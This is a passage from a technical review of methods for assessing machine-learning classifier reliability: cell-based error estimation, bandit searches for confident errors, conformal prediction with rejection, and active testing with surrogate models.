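| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

If the test examples are typical of use, the test set and the cells should give similar error rates, but in the first three rows the cells give lower ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness to small changes in the input. Another possible reason is that the networks supplied the labels in empty cells, which would hide some of their errors. This would explain why the gap is widest for the sparse data, though smoothing the operational profile could also contribute.

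The paper reports a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899% for the main example, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This limit allows for random variation in the samples but not for wrong labels in empty cells. It matches the paper's formula only if the figure listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If that figure is a variance, the formula gives a limit of about 0.9%.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. The mobile robot in Gu and Easwaran's experiments had 24 sensor readings. Dividing each reading into ten intervals gives 10²⁴ cells, and running 300 tests in each would require 3 × 10²⁶ labels. Most of these cells would never occur in use, so Zhao and colleagues propose testing only the most common ones and assuming that every prediction in the rest is wrong. If the tested cells contain 99% of the inputs that occur in use and have an average error rate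 of 0.1%, the overall estimate is 1.1%, nearly all of it from the untested cells. This works only if most inputs fall in a manageable number of cells. If a million recorded inputs all fall in different cells, testing a few thousand cells covers almost none of them.

For images, they compressed each picture to 8 or 16 features with another neural network, then tested the most common cells with both ordinary and slightly altered images. The alterations probably explain why the estimates for images are higher than the test errors. The 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 took 6.7 seconds each, or about 43 hours in total.

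### Searching for confident errors

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish tests that estimate how often a system fails from tests that try to find as many failures as possible. The cell method estimates how often a system fails. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, developed a method of the second kind to find "unknown unknowns", errors a classifier makes with high confidence.

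Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs on data in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. It could learn to rely on colour and confidently classify a white dog as a cat. They assume that such errors cluster in parts of the input space and that the available features can describe those parts. Their method needs only the classifier's predictions and confidences, and a person who can label a limited number of inputs.

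The method starts with all inputs that the classifier assigned to one important class with more than 65% confidence. It groups them using short descriptions, such as the presence of certain image patches. It chooses the descriptions so that inputs in a group have similar features and similar confidence, while different groups are far apart.

A bandit algorithm then decides which group to sample next. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, who must balance trying new machines against returning to those that have paid out. In a standard version, the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

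average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of labels from that group and N is the total so far. If each error earns a reward of 1, a group with 10 errors in 50 labels scores 0.63 after 100 labels in total. A group with no errors in five labels scores 1.36 and goes next, because five labels say so little about it. Lakkaraju and colleagues also subtract a small cost for each label and give less weight to old results as a group runs out of inputs.

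The tests used the animal photographs and three sets of text. In one of the text sets, the classifier learned from electronics reviews and judged book reviews. The person could label 20% of the confident predictions. The method earned more reward than random sampling, labelling the least confident predictions, or labelling the inputs farthest from the training data, even though the last strategy needs access to that data. In the animal test, the algorithm often sampled groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It sampled white cats less often because the classifier rarely got them wrong.

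This is good evidence that labels from one part of a region can help find errors in the rest of it. However, Bansal and Weld (2018) point out in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that the reward is the same for finding a new kind of error as for finding another example of a known one. On the animal photographs, even the best possible bandit strategy mostly returned tabby cats near a cage. An algorithm that keeps returning to one group of errors can miss others entirely.

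Even a well-calibrated classifier will make some errors above 65% confidence. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, therefore divide the number of errors found by the number implied by the classifier's confidence. If 50 labelled predictions have an average confidence of 80%, ten should be wrong. Finding ten errors gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence of overconfidence, while finding 20 gives a ratio of 2.

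By this standard, the bandit search is less impressive. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, ran it 1,000 times on animal photographs with 50 labels per run, and its average ratio was close to 1. They did better by labelling images for which an alteration unusually small for the prediction's confidence level changed the prediction. That search found errors at four times the expected rate over the first 20 labels and more than twice the expected rate over all 50.

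A search for errors also provides little assurance about the groups where it finds none. The bandit soon stops sampling a group whose first few labels show no errors, but three tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. An engineer who wants to trust the model on that group has to test more examples from it.

### Conformal prediction in each region

Random tests measure the error rate of a fixed rule for accepting predictions. Conformal prediction instead starts from an error rate ε the user will tolerate, and uses held-out labelled data to decide which predictions to accept. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use conformal prediction to accept or reject predictions when there are two classes.

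The method needs a score for how strange an input would be with a given label. With an ensemble, this could be the share of members that vote against the label. For a new input, the method tries each label in turn and computes

p = share of examples, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one.

The system keeps every label whose p is greater than ε. If exactly one label remains, the system predicts that label. Otherwise, it rejects the input.

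The set of remaining labels contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, however poor the model is. The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the scores.

The error rate among accepted predictions can be higher than ε. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive

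error rate of accepted predictions = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

If ε is 5%, 1% of the sets are empty and 40% contain one label, then 10% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 90% of inputs come from a region where the set misses the true label 1% of the time, and the rest from a region where it misses 41% of the time, the overall rate is still 5%. Using separate held-out data for each region avoids this, because the same proof then applies within each region.

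Suppose an ensemble votes unanimously on 100 held-out examples in each of two regions. It is right every time in the first region but wrong ten times in the second. It then votes unanimously for class A on a new input in each region. In the first, p for class B is 1/101, or about 1%, so with ε at 5% the method eliminates B and predicts A. In the second, p for class B is 11/101, or about 11%, so both labels remain and the system rejects the input. Only the labelled examples show that the same unanimous vote deserves more confidence in the first region.

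A region with n held-out examples cannot produce a p below 1/(n + 1). With fewer than 19 examples and ε at 5%, the method cannot eliminate any label, so it rejects every input, which is sensible in an empty region. Borrowing examples from a neighbouring region would make it possible to accept predictions, but the new input would no longer be exchangeable with those examples and the guarantee would be lost. Even 19 examples are few in practice. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that when the held-out set is fixed, as it usually is, the formula for accepted predictions is approximately right only if that set is large. A stricter version must also allow for an unlucky choice of held-out examples.

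### Using disagreement to choose the tests

Since labels are scarce, an engineer could spend more of them where the ensemble members disagree. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, develop this idea with a second model, called a surrogate, which can be an ensemble. When the system predicts a quantity, the probability of choosing an input for labelling is proportional to

(system's prediction − surrogate's average prediction)² + surrogate's variance.

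The tests therefore go mainly to inputs where the surrogate contradicts the system or is itself uncertain.

Choosing tests this way makes the system look worse than it is unless the engineer corrects for it. Suppose an ensemble disagrees on 100 of 1,000 inputs and is wrong on 40 of them. It agrees on the other 900 and is wrong on nine, so its overall error rate is 4.9%. If the engineer labels 50 inputs of each kind, about 20.5% of the labelled predictions will be wrong. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 inputs brings the estimate back to 4.9%. Kossen and colleagues use a more general form of this correction, which gives more weight to inputs that were less likely to be chosen. They report that their method needs far fewer labels than random testing for an equally precise estimate.

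The correction is right on average, but it does not make shared errors easy to find. If the engineer labels 90 contested inputs and only ten unanimous ones, there is a 90% chance that the ten include none of the nine shared errors. The estimate will then be about 4%, with no sign that the members can be wrong when they agree. If the ten include one shared error, the estimate rises to about 13%. If the engineer labels no unanimous inputs, no weighting can correct the estimate.

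Lakkaraju and colleagues make a similar objection to query by committee and other methods that use a model's own uncertainty to choose which points to label. These methods find errors where the model's confidence is already low, so they are unsuited to finding errors made with high confidence.

Kossen and colleagues advise against using the system as its own surrogate, because the two can never disagree. They suggest using a different kind of model, and found that random forests can help evaluate neural networks. They also recommend retraining the surrogate on each new test label, so that finding one shared error can direct further tests to similar inputs. But a surrogate trained on the same data can still make the same mistakes, as Shah and colleagues' four architectures did when they all relied on the digit.

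The engineer must therefore test some randomly chosen inputs on which all the ensemble members agree. To support a claim that at most 1% of these unanimous predictions are wrong in a region, the engineer needs about 300 tests of them there without an error, however closely the members agree.
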